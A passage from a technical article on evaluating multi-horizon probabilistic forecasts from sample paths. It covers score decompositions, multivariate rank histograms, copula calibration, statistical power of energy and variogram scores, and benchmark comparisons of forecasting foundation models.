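| Forecast | Quiet days | Busy days | Average pinball loss, level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 220 | 5 |
| Recalibrated | 190 | 210 | 1 |
| Constant | 200 | 200 | 5 |

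Miscalibration is 4, discrimination is 4 and uncertainty is 5, so the original forecast scores 4 − 4 + 5 = 5, the same as predicting 200 loaves every Wednesday. The original forecast correctly separates quiet days from busy ones but exaggerates the difference, and the rule "100 plus half the forecast" corrects this.

The split works the same way for the CRPS. In the earlier simulation, outcomes are normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes daily. Here are the ideal and climatological forecasters, plus one who knows each day's mean but always forecasts one unit too high:

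| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| One unit too high | 0.835 | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.798 |

The biased forecaster has the worst score but the same discrimination as the ideal one, so subtracting one unit makes the forecast ideal.

Recalibration is the difficult step with real data. Grouping identical forecasts worked for the Wednesdays because there were only two distinct forecasts. If every forecast is different, each group has a single outcome, the recalibrated forecasts fit perfectly, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) instead require that the recalibrated distribution never moves down when the forecast distribution moves up. Under this constraint,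 no component is negative. They criticise Hersbach's widely used decomposition from 2000 because its components can be negative and then have no clear meaning.

Until recently, evaluators had no formal test of whether a difference in one of the components was more than noise. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, derive the sampling distribution of the components and use it to test whether two forecasts are equally miscalibrated or discriminate equally well. They recalibrate with a straight line, like the rule for the Wednesdays, because flexible methods can overfit. The line has to minimise the same score that the evaluator decomposes, which again guarantees nonnegative components.

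The example is the 1% quantile of daily returns on a US stock index future from 2008 to 2022. Banks use this quantile as a measure of risk.

| Model | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | p-value of calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, which uses prices within the day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 | 0.003 |
| GARCH, a standard volatility model | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 | 0.006 |
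| Quantile of the last 250 days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 | 0.321 |

The calibration test rejects the two best forecasts and passes the worst one, which hardly reacts when a crisis begins. Banking rules rely on calibration tests, so they can favor a worse model. In a second application, professional and consumer forecasts of US inflation were about equally calibrated, and their overall scores typically didn't differ significantly. The professionals did discriminate better according to the new test. Dimitriadis and Puke note that their tests can be conservative and so may miss real differences.

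An evaluator can also split the score of a path functional into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. In the normal example, the independent forecast has a CRPS of 1.090 for the total. Its discrimination is zero because the forecast is the same on every occasion, so the score is the sum of 0.020 for miscalibration and 1.070 for uncertainty.

### Calibrated at every horizon, miscalibrated along the path

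None of the single-horizon checks can detect that error of 0.020. The independent forecast in the normal example has a flat rank histogram at both horizons, and its 90% intervals each cover 90% of outcomes. Its paths imply that both outcomes fall inside their intervals 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With the true correlation of 0.8, this happens about 85% of the time, because the misses tend to occur together.

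Hamill's paper describes the same problem for weather maps, where every grid point can have a flat histogram although the covariances between points are wrong. Histograms of combinations of variables reveal it. For the independent forecast, the evaluator can rank the total of the two days and their difference:

| Quantity ranked | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
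| Either day alone | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| Difference | 0.2% | 43% | 0.2% |

Ignoring a positive correlation makes the forecast distribution of totals too narrow, which produces a U-shaped histogram. It also makes the distribution of differences too wide, which produces a histogram with a steep dome.

### Simultaneous bands

A *simultaneous band* gives an interval at every horizon, chosen so that the entire path stays inside all of them with a stated probability. Intervals that are right one at a time don't form such a band. For 14 independent days, 90% intervals would contain the whole path only 23% of the time. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) has a similar calculation for curves of estimated effects rather than forecasts. It finds that 95% intervals at eight horizons contain the whole curve in 63–68% of cases.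 (Independence gives 66%, and with jointly normal errors no dependence can give less, so the lower end of that range is probably simulation error.)

Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to construct a simultaneous band from sample paths:

1. Compute a centre and a scale at each horizon, such as the median and the median absolute deviation from it.
2. For each path, find its largest distance from the centre over all horizons, measured in units of the scale.
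3. Take the quantile of these m distances at the desired level, and call it c.
4. At each horizon, the band extends c scale units on either side of the centre.

In the five-path ensemble, the medians are 11 and 12 and the scales are 2 and 3. The paths' largest scaled distances from the medians are 1.5, 0.5, 0, 1 and 3.5, so an 80% band, which contains four of the five paths, has c = 1.5. The band runs from 8 to 14 on the first day and from 7.5 to 16.5 on the second, so the outcome of 17 on the second day lies just outside. Reversing the second column leaves the marginals unchanged but raises c to 2.67, which widens the band to 5.7–16.3 on the first day and 4–20 on the second.

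For the normal example, the true 90% band is ±1.85 at both horizons. The independent forecast gives ±1.95, which contains both outcomes 92% of the time. The cautious band described earlier, which splits the permitted error equally between the horizons, is ±1.96. To check a band, the evaluator calculates the share of origins at which the whole outcome path stayed inside it. This detects wrong joint coverage, but it doesn't show whether the error comes from the marginals, the dependence or both.

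Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a band made from the model's own paths inherits the model's errors. *Conformal prediction* can correct the band by setting c from past outcomes. The evaluator computes the largest scaled distance for the actual outcomes at each of, say, 99 origins that the model didn't train on, and uses the 90th smallest of these distances as c. If the next origin is exchangeable with these 99, the band contains its whole path with at least 90% probability. Drifting time series violate this assumption. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) develops joint regions for whole paths that aim for the right coverage under current conditions, not only on average.

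A neural network can also produce the band directly. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains one to minimise the largest pinball loss over the horizons. For an upper limit at level 0.95, each unit above the limit adds 19 times as much loss as each unit of gap below it, so when the path breaches the limit, the breach usually causes the largest loss. Training adjusts the limit until breaches cause the largest loss in 5% of cases. Very small breaches add less loss than the largest gap and don't count towards this 5%, so the whole path stays below the limit slightly less than 95% of the time.

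### Rank histograms for whole paths

Paths have no natural order from lowest to highest, so ranking them takes an extra step. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (Gneiting and four colleagues, 2008) set out the general procedure. A *pre-rank function* assigns one number to each path and one to the outcome, and the evaluator ranks the outcome's number among the paths' numbers. Any function can be used if it treats the outcome and the paths alike. The total and the difference in the table above are pre-rank functions, as is every other path functional.

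The 2008 paper's own pre-rank, the *multivariate rank*, counts how many members of the set, including the path itself, lie at or below the path on every day. In the five-path ensemble, the paths have pre-ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the outcome has 5, so the outcome's rank is 5 out of 6. In the reversed ensemble, most paths cross each other, so four have pre-rank 1 and one has 2. The outcome has pre-rank 4 and therefore the highest rank.

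The multivariate rank is useless for long paths because paths cross. If days are independent, the chance that one path lies below another on all 14 days is 1 in 16,384. Nearly every path among 1,000 then has a pre-rank of 1, and random tie-breaking makes the histogram flat whatever the forecast. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) reports flat histograms with 15 dimensions and 19 paths, even when the forecast standard deviation was half or twice the true one. Larger ensembles didn't appear to solve the problem.

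They proposed two replacements. The *average rank* is the mean of a path's ranks on the individual days. The *band depth* measures how central a path is on each day, averaged over the days. The average rank detects wrong dependence because independent daily errors cancel. Suppose the forecast treats 14 days as independent, but demand actually stays at the same quantile level throughout. The standard deviation of the outcome's average rank is then about 3.7 (√14) times that of the paths, so the outcome is often the highest or lowest and the histogram is U-shaped.

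Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested smaller errors over five time steps with correct marginals. The true correlation between neighbouring steps was 0.72, and the forecasts used 0.61 or 0.78. Both new histograms were U-shaped when the forecast dependence was too weak and dome-shaped when it was too strong. An average-rank histogram also takes these shapes when the marginals are too narrow or too wide, so the evaluator should check the single-horizon histograms first.

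Allen and colleagues prefer pre-ranks that each target one feature. In a simulation with ten dimensions, 20 paths and 10,000 outcomes, they gave the forecasts errors in the mean, the variance or the correlation. The table combines their findings with those of Thorarinsdottir and colleagues:

| Pre-rank | What its histogram detects | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | Bias, wrong dependence | Goes flat over many horizons |
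| Average rank | Bias, wrong dependence, large errors in spread | Missed variance errors of 15–25% |
| Band depth | Wrong spread, wrong dependence | Can't distinguish too high from too low |
| Energy score of each path, treated as the outcome | Almost any error | Nearly the same shape for every error |
| Mean of the path | Bias, wrong spread of the total | Responds slightly to variance and dependence errors |
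| Variance along the path | Wrong variance, wrong dependence | Can't separate the two |
| Variation between neighbouring days, divided by the variance along the path | Wrong dependence | Ignores bias and wrong spread |

### Copula calibration

Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, extend the multivariate rank to any joint forecast distribution. Let H(y) be the forecast probability that a path lies at or below the observed path y on every day. If the forecast is calibrated, H(y) is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for a single horizon, but small values are more common for several horizons. They therefore compute the probability that a path X from the forecast has H(X) at or below H(y). They call this the *copula probability integral transform*, and a forecast is *copula calibrated* if the transform's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

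With sample paths, the evaluator computes, for the outcome and for each path, the share of paths that lie at or below it on every day, then records the fraction of paths whose share is no larger than the outcome's. For large ensembles, the histogram of these fractions looks almost the same as the multivariate rank histogram. If every marginal is calibrated, the histogram depends only on the copulas of the forecast and the outcome. For example, if such a forecast treats two days as independent but both outcomes always fall at the same quantile level, 14% of the fractions fall below 0.1 and 23% above 0.9.

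Wrong marginals can also make the histogram uneven, so an uneven histogram doesn't by itself show that the copula is wrong. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) recommends checking each marginal and the copula together. Ziegel and Gneiting suggest additional histograms that replace "at or below on every day" with other directions, such as high on Monday and low on Tuesday. In a test with 50 dimensions, correct marginals and a wrong copula, the new histograms detected the error, while multivariate rank histograms from eight sampled paths had trouble detecting it. However, the new method used the full forecast distribution. An evaluator with only sample paths needs many of them to estimate the same quantities, and the crossing problem returns over many horizons.

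Forecasts with a covariance matrix can be checked without ranks, because the squared distance in the Dawid-Sebastiani score should average H, the number of horizons. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, apply this check to joint forecasts of five weather variables at Korean stations, where the average should be 5. It was 4.2 one hour ahead, so those forecasts were too wide, and 6.3 twelve hours ahead, where they were too narrow. The check can't detect ignored dependence if the variances are right, as in the normal example, where the average was 2 for both forecasts.

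### Sharpness of path functionals

Re-pairing the values in the table of paths doesn't change the sharpness at any single horizon, but it can change the sharpness of a path functional. The independent forecast in the normal example gives the total a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1.90. Its 90% interval for the total is therefore 4.7 units wide instead of 6.2, but it covers only 78% of outcomes.

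The gap grows with the number of days. For the bakery's fortnightly total, with demand correlations of 0.8^k between days k apart, the 90% interval is 616 loaves wide. Treating the days as independent narrows it to 246 loaves, but the narrower interval contains the actual total only 49% of the time. Comparing interval widths alone would favour the independent forecast, even though it can leave the bakery short of flour.

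Wrong dependence can also make a forecast less sharp. For the difference between the two horizons, the independent forecast has a standard deviation of 1.41, while the true value is 0.63. Yi and Seo give a more extreme example with two air pressure measurements at the same station and time, which are almost perfectly correlated. Removing the correlations from their forecasts widened the distribution of the difference between the two measurements by a factor of 9.3 one hour ahead and 31.9 two days ahead.

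One can also measure the sharpness of the joint forecast for the two days by the area of the smallest region that contains 90% of the forecast probability. In the normal example, this region is an ellipse of area 8.7 for the correct forecast and a circle of area 14.5 for the independent one. The circle is two thirds larger but contains the outcome only 88% of the time.

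## How many paths and forecast origins a score needs

A proper score favours the true distribution on average, but with few outcomes a wrong forecast can score better by chance. In simulations by Alexander and colleagues, the energy score ranked the models correctly when averaged over 5,000 outcomes. With 100 outcomes, three of the four wrong models they plotted sometimes scored better than the true one.

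How often this happens depends on the number of paths m in each ensemble, the number of forecast origins n, and the dimension d, which is the number of horizons times the number of series. The bakery's 14-day forecast has d = 14 for one product and d = 280 for twenty. More origins average out the chance variation in the outcomes. Two ensembles from the same model also get different scores on the same day because their paths are drawn at random, and more paths reduce this noise.

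### A power calculation

The *power* of a score is the probability that a test based on it detects a given error. In the normal example, suppose an evaluator uses the fair energy score to compare the correct forecast with the independent one, with 30 origins that don't affect each other and 100 separately drawn paths per forecast.

1. The independent forecast's expected score is worse by 0.868 − 0.843 = 0.025.
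2. At a single origin the difference between the two scores varies widely around 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.109.
3. The average difference over 30 origins has a standard deviation of 0.109/√30 = 0.020.
4. If the forecasts were equally good, the average difference would exceed 1.645 × 0.020 = 0.033 only 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore counts anything above 0.033 as a detection.
5. The average difference actually centres on 0.025, which is below that threshold. It exceeds 0.033 with a probability of about 35%.

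So the evaluator would miss a correlation of 0.8 about two times in three. A power of 80% requires about 6.2 × (standard deviation / expected difference)² origins, which is 120 here.

The same calculation for other ensemble sizes, and for the variogram score with p = 0.5, gives:

| Paths per forecast | Energy score: power with 30 origins | Energy score: origins for 80% power | Variogram score: power with 30 origins | Variogram score: origins for 80% power |
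|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18% | 350 | 92% | 20 |
| 100 | 35% | 120 | 93% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 24 | 94% | 19 |
| Unlimited | 99% | 13 | 94% | 19 |

With unlimited paths, the energy score needs only 13 origins to detect a forecast that ignores the correlation, although ignoring it raises the score by just 3%. Sampling noise from the paths makes the difference harder to detect. At 100 paths, this noise accounts for about 90% of the variance of the score difference, and the outcomes account for the other 10%. For the variogram score, the noise accounts for about 4%.

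The variogram score does well here because the true correlation is positive. If the correlation were −0.8, the variogram score would need about 240 origins to detect the error, even with unlimited paths, while the energy score would still need 13. In the original example, the CRPS of the two-day total, the quantity that matters for ordering flour, needs about 220 origins. The average CRPS over the two horizons never detects the error.

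### Nineteen kinds of error

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, ran this kind of calculation by simulation for 19 forecast errors. Eleven affect the marginal distributions and six affect the correlations. In the other two, the forecast has one peak and the true distribution has two, or the reverse. They used 30 independent outcomes, dimensions from 16 to 4,096 and up to 16,384 paths. They estimated the mean and variance of each score difference from 1,000 trials.

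They set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score, which uses the forecast's full density, detects it 80% of the time. A score that does as well as the logarithmic score therefore has a power of 0.80, and one that doesn't respond to the error at all has 0.05, the rate of false alarms. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the dimensions:

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
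|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean wrong | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| All means wrong by the same amount | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| All standard deviations wrong | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Misses a positive correlation between all pairs | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Misses correlations within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Misses the skewness of the outcomes | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
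| Has one peak instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The averages use the best ensemble size for each dimension. Picking the best of several noisy estimates is probably why the CRPS average for missing correlations is 0.08 instead of 0.05. It also makes the scores look better than they would in real evaluations, which seldom use the best ensemble size.

The Dawid-Sebastiani score does best on correlations, but the simulated data in those rows are normally distributed, the case it is designed for. It does no better than the other scores on the two-peaked outcomes. The CRPS and the energy score do well where the variogram score does badly, and vice versa, so Marcotte and colleagues suggest combining them.

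The CRPS and the energy score detected wrong means as well as the logarithmic score did with up to 32 dimensions and at least 1,024 paths. When there were fewer paths than dimensions, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the logarithmic score. For missing correlations, the energy score reached a power of 50% only with 16 dimensions and at least 8,192 paths. The variogram score depended much less on the number of paths, as in the calculation above. The energy and variogram scores would both have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score.

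The energy score looks worse in these results than in those of Ziel and Berk, and much of the difference comes from the number of outcomes. A test statistic grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so their range of about 3 to 8 with 256 outcomes would be about 1.0 to 2.7 with 30, which corresponds to a power between 27% and 86%.

The tuning also makes the errors smaller as the dimension grows. The missed correlation between all pairs is 0.21 with 16 dimensions and 0.0012 with 4,096. Even the smaller correlation matters, because it is shared by more than eight million pairs. It makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.4 times what the independent forecast implies, compared with twice for 16 dimensions. Scoring the total therefore makes this error easier to find. With 16 dimensions, 30 outcomes and a very large ensemble, the CRPS of the total has a power of about 62%.

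Another of the 19 errors is a correlation that alternates in sign from one dimension to the next. A forecast that misses this pattern gets the standard deviation of the total wrong by only about a tenth, so scoring the total is of little use for detecting the error. Pic and colleagues suspect a general trade-off. Strictly proper scores respond to every error but often weakly, while a score aimed at one feature responds strongly to errors in that feature and may not respond to others.

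### Errors that cost money

The synthetic errors aren't tied to any financial loss, so Marcotte and colleagues also simulated an operator of solar plants. The operator decides a day ahead which 50 plants to run and how much electricity to sell, and pays a penalty of ten times the price for any shortfall. The researchers fitted a forecasting model to real solar data, treated it as the truth, and introduced three errors. The forecasts covered 137 plants over 72 ten-minute steps, so d = 9,864, with m = 100 and n = 30.

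| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break all correlations | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiply every value by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Add 0.05 to every value | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The logarithmic score detected all three errors with a power of 1.00. The CRPS did not detect the broken correlations at all, and the variogram score did not detect the added constant, which was the most expensive error. The constant is only 1.6% of the average value, but it is probably so expensive because solar plants produce nothing at night, while the faulty forecast still predicts a little electricity and the operator pays a penalty for not delivering it.

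The powers in the middle row are uncertain, since the paper's appendix gives 0.37, 0.30 and 0.30 for the same error. The appendix also repeats the test on air pollution and electricity data. The power was again 0.05 for the CRPS with broken correlations and for the variogram score with an added constant. But the energy score's power for broken correlations fell to about 0.35 on both datasets, and the variogram score's fell to 0.30 and 0.71. Even these values are somewhat too high, because Marcotte and colleagues reused the same 100 paths as outcomes and as ensembles, which leaves out part of the sampling noise.

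All of this evidence dates from 2023 and comes from synthetic data or from models fitted to real data, because calculating power requires knowing the true distribution. Evaluators with other data can use it as a warning. If a score can't detect an error in a simple simulation with the same m, n and d, there is little reason to trust it to detect that error in practice.

Marcotte and colleagues also surveyed how papers on multivariate forecasting set up their tests. On five of six standard datasets, the usual test had only five or seven forecast origins, with 100 to 1,000 paths and between 240 and 60,000 dimensions. In the normal example, which has just two dimensions, seven origins and 1,000 paths give the energy score a power of 39%. The electricity dataset has 5,790 hourly time points, enough for about 240 separate days, but evaluations typically used seven. Marcotte and colleagues recommend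 many more origins and paths.

### The Diebold-Mariano test and overlapping forecasts

With real data, the evaluator has to use the observed score differences to estimate how much they vary. The Diebold-Mariano test does this and divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the test for proper scores in general. If two forecasts have the same expected score, the test statistic is approximately standard normal for large n, so values beyond about ±2 count as significant.

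Overlapping forecasts make the standard error of the average score hard to estimate. If the bakery issues a 14-day forecast every day and scores each whole path, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts share 13 of their 14 days. A street festival that doubles demand on one day then affects 14 scores in a row, and a standard error that treats those scores as independent counts one surprise as 14 separate pieces of evidence.

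To allow for this, the test adds the *autocovariances* of the score differences, which measure how differences k origins apart vary together:

DM = D̄ / √[(γ_0 + 2γ_1 + … + 2γ_{H−1}) / n].

Here D̄ is the average difference, γ_0 is the variance of the differences and γ_k is their autocovariance at lag k. The sum stops at H − 1 because ideal H-step-ahead forecasts have uncorrelated errors when their origins are at least H steps apart.

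Suppose each score difference behaves like a sum of independent contributions from its 14 days. The sum in the formula is then 14γ_0, so 365 daily origins contain about as much evidence as 26 independent ones. Weekly origins over the same year contain the same amount, as do fortnightly origins, whose forecast periods don't overlap. An evaluator who uses the daily origins but leaves out the autocovariances gets a standard error 3.7 times too small, and would find a significant difference between two equally good forecasts 60% of the time.

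Ziel and Berk note that non-overlapping windows are better statistically but don't always suit the application. In their airline example, the 12-month paths start three months apart, so neighbouring paths share nine months. Overlapping origins can still be worth scoring when forecasts take little compute, because real forecasts change from day to day and each one adds some information.

The formula becomes unreliable when H is large compared with n. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that the estimated sum is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead, which leaves no standard error to divide by. An older correction from 1997, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment, shrinks the statistic by the factor

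√[(n + 1 − 2H + H(H − 1)/n) / n]

and compares it with a t distribution instead of a normal one. For 30 daily origins and 14-day paths, the factor is 0.55, so a statistic of 3 becomes 1.65 and is no longer significant. *Forecaster's Dilemma* also describes an estimator that chooses the number of autocovariances from the sample size, as the largest whole number up to n^(1/4). That is only 4 for a year of daily origins, too few for 14-day paths.

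Score differences can be dependent even without overlap. The test assumes that they have a constant mean and that their autocovariances depend only on the distance between origins, which fails if one model is better in summer and the other in winter. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that strong autocorrelation can make the test find differences that don't exist or miss ones that do. This happened when the paper compared inflation forecasts with two naive benchmarks. A naive forecast can be wrong in the same direction for months, which makes the score differences strongly autocorrelated. Evaluations of sample paths often use a naive baseline too, so it is sensible to plot the score differences over time before trusting the test.

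*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective by Diebold, adds that the test is for comparing forecasts, not the models that produced them. A significant result means one set of forecasts scored better over the period tested, and a retrained version of the same model would produce different forecasts.

Resampling is an alternative to estimating autocovariances. Yao and colleagues compared a one-step version of their path generator with a rival on a single dataset by repeatedly drawing blocks of consecutive origins, each as long as the forecast, to keep neighbouring scores together. At a horizon of 96 steps, the ratio of the losses was 1.02, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.07, so the models were indistinguishable. At 720 steps, the ratio was 0.855, with an interval from 0.773 to 0.858. An estimate so close to the upper end of its interval suggests that the test period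 contained very few independent blocks of that length.

### More paths, same number of outcomes

Current models can generate large ensembles quickly, so Yao and colleagues could test the effect of using more paths. They compared the larger, 300-million-parameter version of PathFM with its main rival, Google's TimesFM-3, using a Gaussian copula to turn TimesFM-3's quantiles into paths. The path score averages several scores of whole paths relative to the seasonal naive forecast, and higher is better. The paths are independent draws, and the intervals come from resampling the 94 forecasting tasks.

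| Paths | PathFM | TimesFM-3 with copula | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.534 | 0.537 | −0.003 | −0.018 to 0.011 |
| 128 | 0.550 | 0.546 | +0.004 | −0.008 to 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.552 | 0.548 | +0.004 | −0.007 to 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.554 | 0.549 | +0.006 | −0.005 to 0.017 |

Going from 32 to 2,000 paths raised PathFM's score from 0.534 to 0.554. This increase is more than three times the largest gap between the two models, and it changed which one came first. PathFM's loss relative to the baseline fell by 4%, and much of that fall probably comes from reducing the finite-ensemble bias described earlier, which adds about 3% to a perfect forecast's loss at 32 paths. PathFM's usual spaced-out noise achieves part of the same gain without extra paths, scoring 0.546 with 32.

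The gap between the models never became significant. The interval is only about 20% narrower with 2,000 paths than with 32, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, not the paths. If the gap of 0.006 is real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 760 tasks of this kind.

Extra paths are still useful to someone who needs the probability of a rare event. Yao and colleagues give the relative standard error of a probability p estimated from m paths as √[(1 − p)/(mp)]. If a model gives a machine a 2% chance of exceeding its vibration limit, 100 paths estimate that chance with a relative error of 70%, and 1,000 paths with 22%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 4,900 paths. More paths reduce only the sampling error around the model's own probability, so if the true chance is 5%, the estimate will still converge to 2%.

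## Experiments that hold the marginals fixed and change the paths

PathFM generates its own paths, but TimesFM-3, which it was compared with, outputs only quantiles at each horizon, as do most leading pretrained models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the main benchmarks, which score each horizon separately and so lead developers to design and train their models to produce good quantiles. Quantiles are also quick to compute, because one evaluation of the network covers many horizons. For a 288-step forecast on one graphics processor, Chronos-2 took 22 milliseconds to return nine quantiles per horizon, and PathFM took 52 milliseconds to return 32 paths. Simulating 32 paths one step at a time would take 9,216 network evaluations.

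A quantile model therefore needs a rule for turning its quantiles into paths before anyone can score those paths. By varying this rule while holding the marginals fixed, researchers can test how much dependence matters.

### From quantiles to paths

The Gaussian-copula completion of Baron and colleagues draws correlated probability levels and looks up the model's quantile at each one, interpolating between the levels the model supplies. This lag-one copula has one parameter, ρ, the correlation between successive values in the series' history.

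The completion needs a rule for levels outside the model's range, which is often 0.1 to 0.9. The rule can repeat the outermost quantile or extrapolate with an exponential tail, as Baron and colleagues do. The choice matters a lot because, if the levels are independent across days, 96% of 14-day paths go outside that range on at least one day.

The estimate of ρ is rough because the correlation between past values differs from the correlation between forecast values. In a random walk, successive past values are almost perfectly correlated, so ρ is close to 1 and the paths are nearly comonotone across horizons. The true correlation is 0.71 between the first and second forecast days and 0.27 between the first and the fourteenth. Still, the comonotone completion makes the standard deviation of the 14-day total only 15% too large, while independence makes it 68% too small.

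Baron and colleagues compared their completion with step-by-step simulation on 16 datasets, using three pretrained models and ten paths per series. The completion's variogram scores were similar or better, and its CRPS was often better, especially at long horizons. On daily data with 14 horizons, the completion was 4, 72 and 100 times as fast for the three models. The copula leaves the marginals unchanged, so it can't explain the better CRPS. Baron and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding the errors that accumulate in step-by-step simulation. The comparison therefore changes both the marginals and the dependence. The three models were also built to forecast many steps at once, so step-by-step simulation might do better with a model designed for it.

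### fps-bench

To compare paths across models, Yao and colleagues built *fps-bench* (2026), short for Forecast Path Score Bench. It uses 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks, leaving out those where missing values prevent some of the scores from being computed. Each model supplies 32 paths per forecast, which the benchmark evaluates with six scores:

- the energy score of the path;
- the energy score of its first value and subsequent increments;
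- the variogram score with p = 0.5;
- the CRPS of the total;
- the CRPS of the maximum;
- the CRPS of the first time the path exceeds its recent historical maximum.

The evaluator divides each loss by the seasonal naive forecast's loss and takes the geometric mean of the 564 ratios (94 tasks times six scores). The path score is one minus this mean, so the naive forecast scores 0 and higher is better.

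Yao and colleagues also built PathFM, the model that tops their benchmark. The larger version scores 0.546, compared with 0.545 for TimesFM-3 with the lag-one copula, a difference well within the noise. The six components show more than the average does:

| Component | PathFM | TimesFM-3 with lag-one copula |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Energy score of increments | 0.460 | 0.457 |
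| Variogram score | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| CRPS of the total | 0.548 | 0.559 |
| CRPS of the maximum | 0.523 | 0.486 |
| CRPS of the crossing time | 0.592 | 0.617 |

PathFM is clearly better on the maximum, and TimesFM-3 is clearly better on totals and crossing times. All six scores also depend on the marginals, so a model can make up for worse dependence with better marginals. TimesFM-3 has the better marginals on fev-bench.

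The benchmark compares PathFM with the best completion tested for each quantile model, which is fair, but it didn't test the same completions for every model. TiRex-2, with a path score of 0.463, appears only with independent levels. The lag-one copula raised the scores of TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 by about 0.05 over independence, so TiRex-2's rank probably understates what its quantiles could achieve.

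How much the completion matters is clearest for TimesFM-3. These are its path scores from the same quantiles, with 32 independently drawn paths:

| Completion | Outermost quantile repeated | Tails extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 0.459 | 0.464 |
| Independent | 0.487 | 0.462 |
| Lag-one Gaussian copula | 0.529 | 0.537 |

The scores range from 0.459 to 0.537, a spread more than four times the gap between TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 when both use the best completion. Part of the spread comes from the tail rule, which changes the marginals beyond the outer quantiles. With the rule fixed, the scores still differ by up to 0.07 to 0.075, so most of the spread comes from dependence. Extrapolating the tails lowers the score of the independent completion, probably because the extreme values are scattered over isolated days.

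Yao and colleagues also tried five more elaborate copulas, and none beat the lag-one copula on TimesFM-3. The best of them reached 0.527.

### The same values in different paths

In the cleanest test, Yao and colleagues took 128 PathFM paths per forecast, kept every value at its horizon, and reassigned the values to paths in two ways. The first assigns them at random. The second draws from the lag-one copula and, at each horizon, gives the largest value to the path with the largest draw, and so on down the ranking.

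| Pairing of PathFM's values | Path score | Shortfall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.552 | – |
| Lag-one ranks | 0.532 | 0.020 (0.015 to 0.027) |
| Random | 0.467 | 0.086 (0.069 to 0.105) |

All three sets of paths have exactly the same marginal scores. Compared with PathFM's own paths, random pairing raises the average loss by 19%, and lag-one pairing, which uses a single correlation estimated from the history, raises it by 5%. That correlation therefore recovers about three quarters of what random pairing loses, and PathFM's learned dependence accounts for the rest. The result covers one model and one simple copula, so a better copula might recover more.

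The lag-one copula should do worst when the history is short, because ρ is then hard to estimate. With 64 past values and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error of ρ is about 0.08. When Yao and colleagues gave both models only 64 past values, PathFM led TimesFM-3 by a significant 0.032. With 8,192 values, the lead was 0.007 and not significant. But shortening the history also changes both models' marginal forecasts, so the copula may not explain all of the change in the lead.

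Choi and colleagues separated dependence between horizons from dependence between variables, using Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on 14 multivariate tasks from fev-bench. For each variable and horizon, they fixed a set of values from the model's quantiles and changed only how those values were joined into paths. They tried four methods. The first links horizons with the lag-one copula, the second links variables at the same horizon with their historical correlations, and the third does both. The fourth copies the pairing from past data, like the *Schaake shuffle* from weather forecasting. For the bakery, it would take past fortnights, rank them separately on each day, and give each path the ranks of one past fortnight.

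The table shows the improvement over random pairing with 100 paths. The last two columns give the CRPS of the average and the maximum over all variables and horizons.

| What the pairing links | Energy score | Variogram score, between horizons | Variogram score, between variables | CRPS of average | CRPS of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 24.6% |
| Variables | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
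| Both | 2.5% | 21.6% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 26.1% |
| Both, from past data | 1.8% | 20.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

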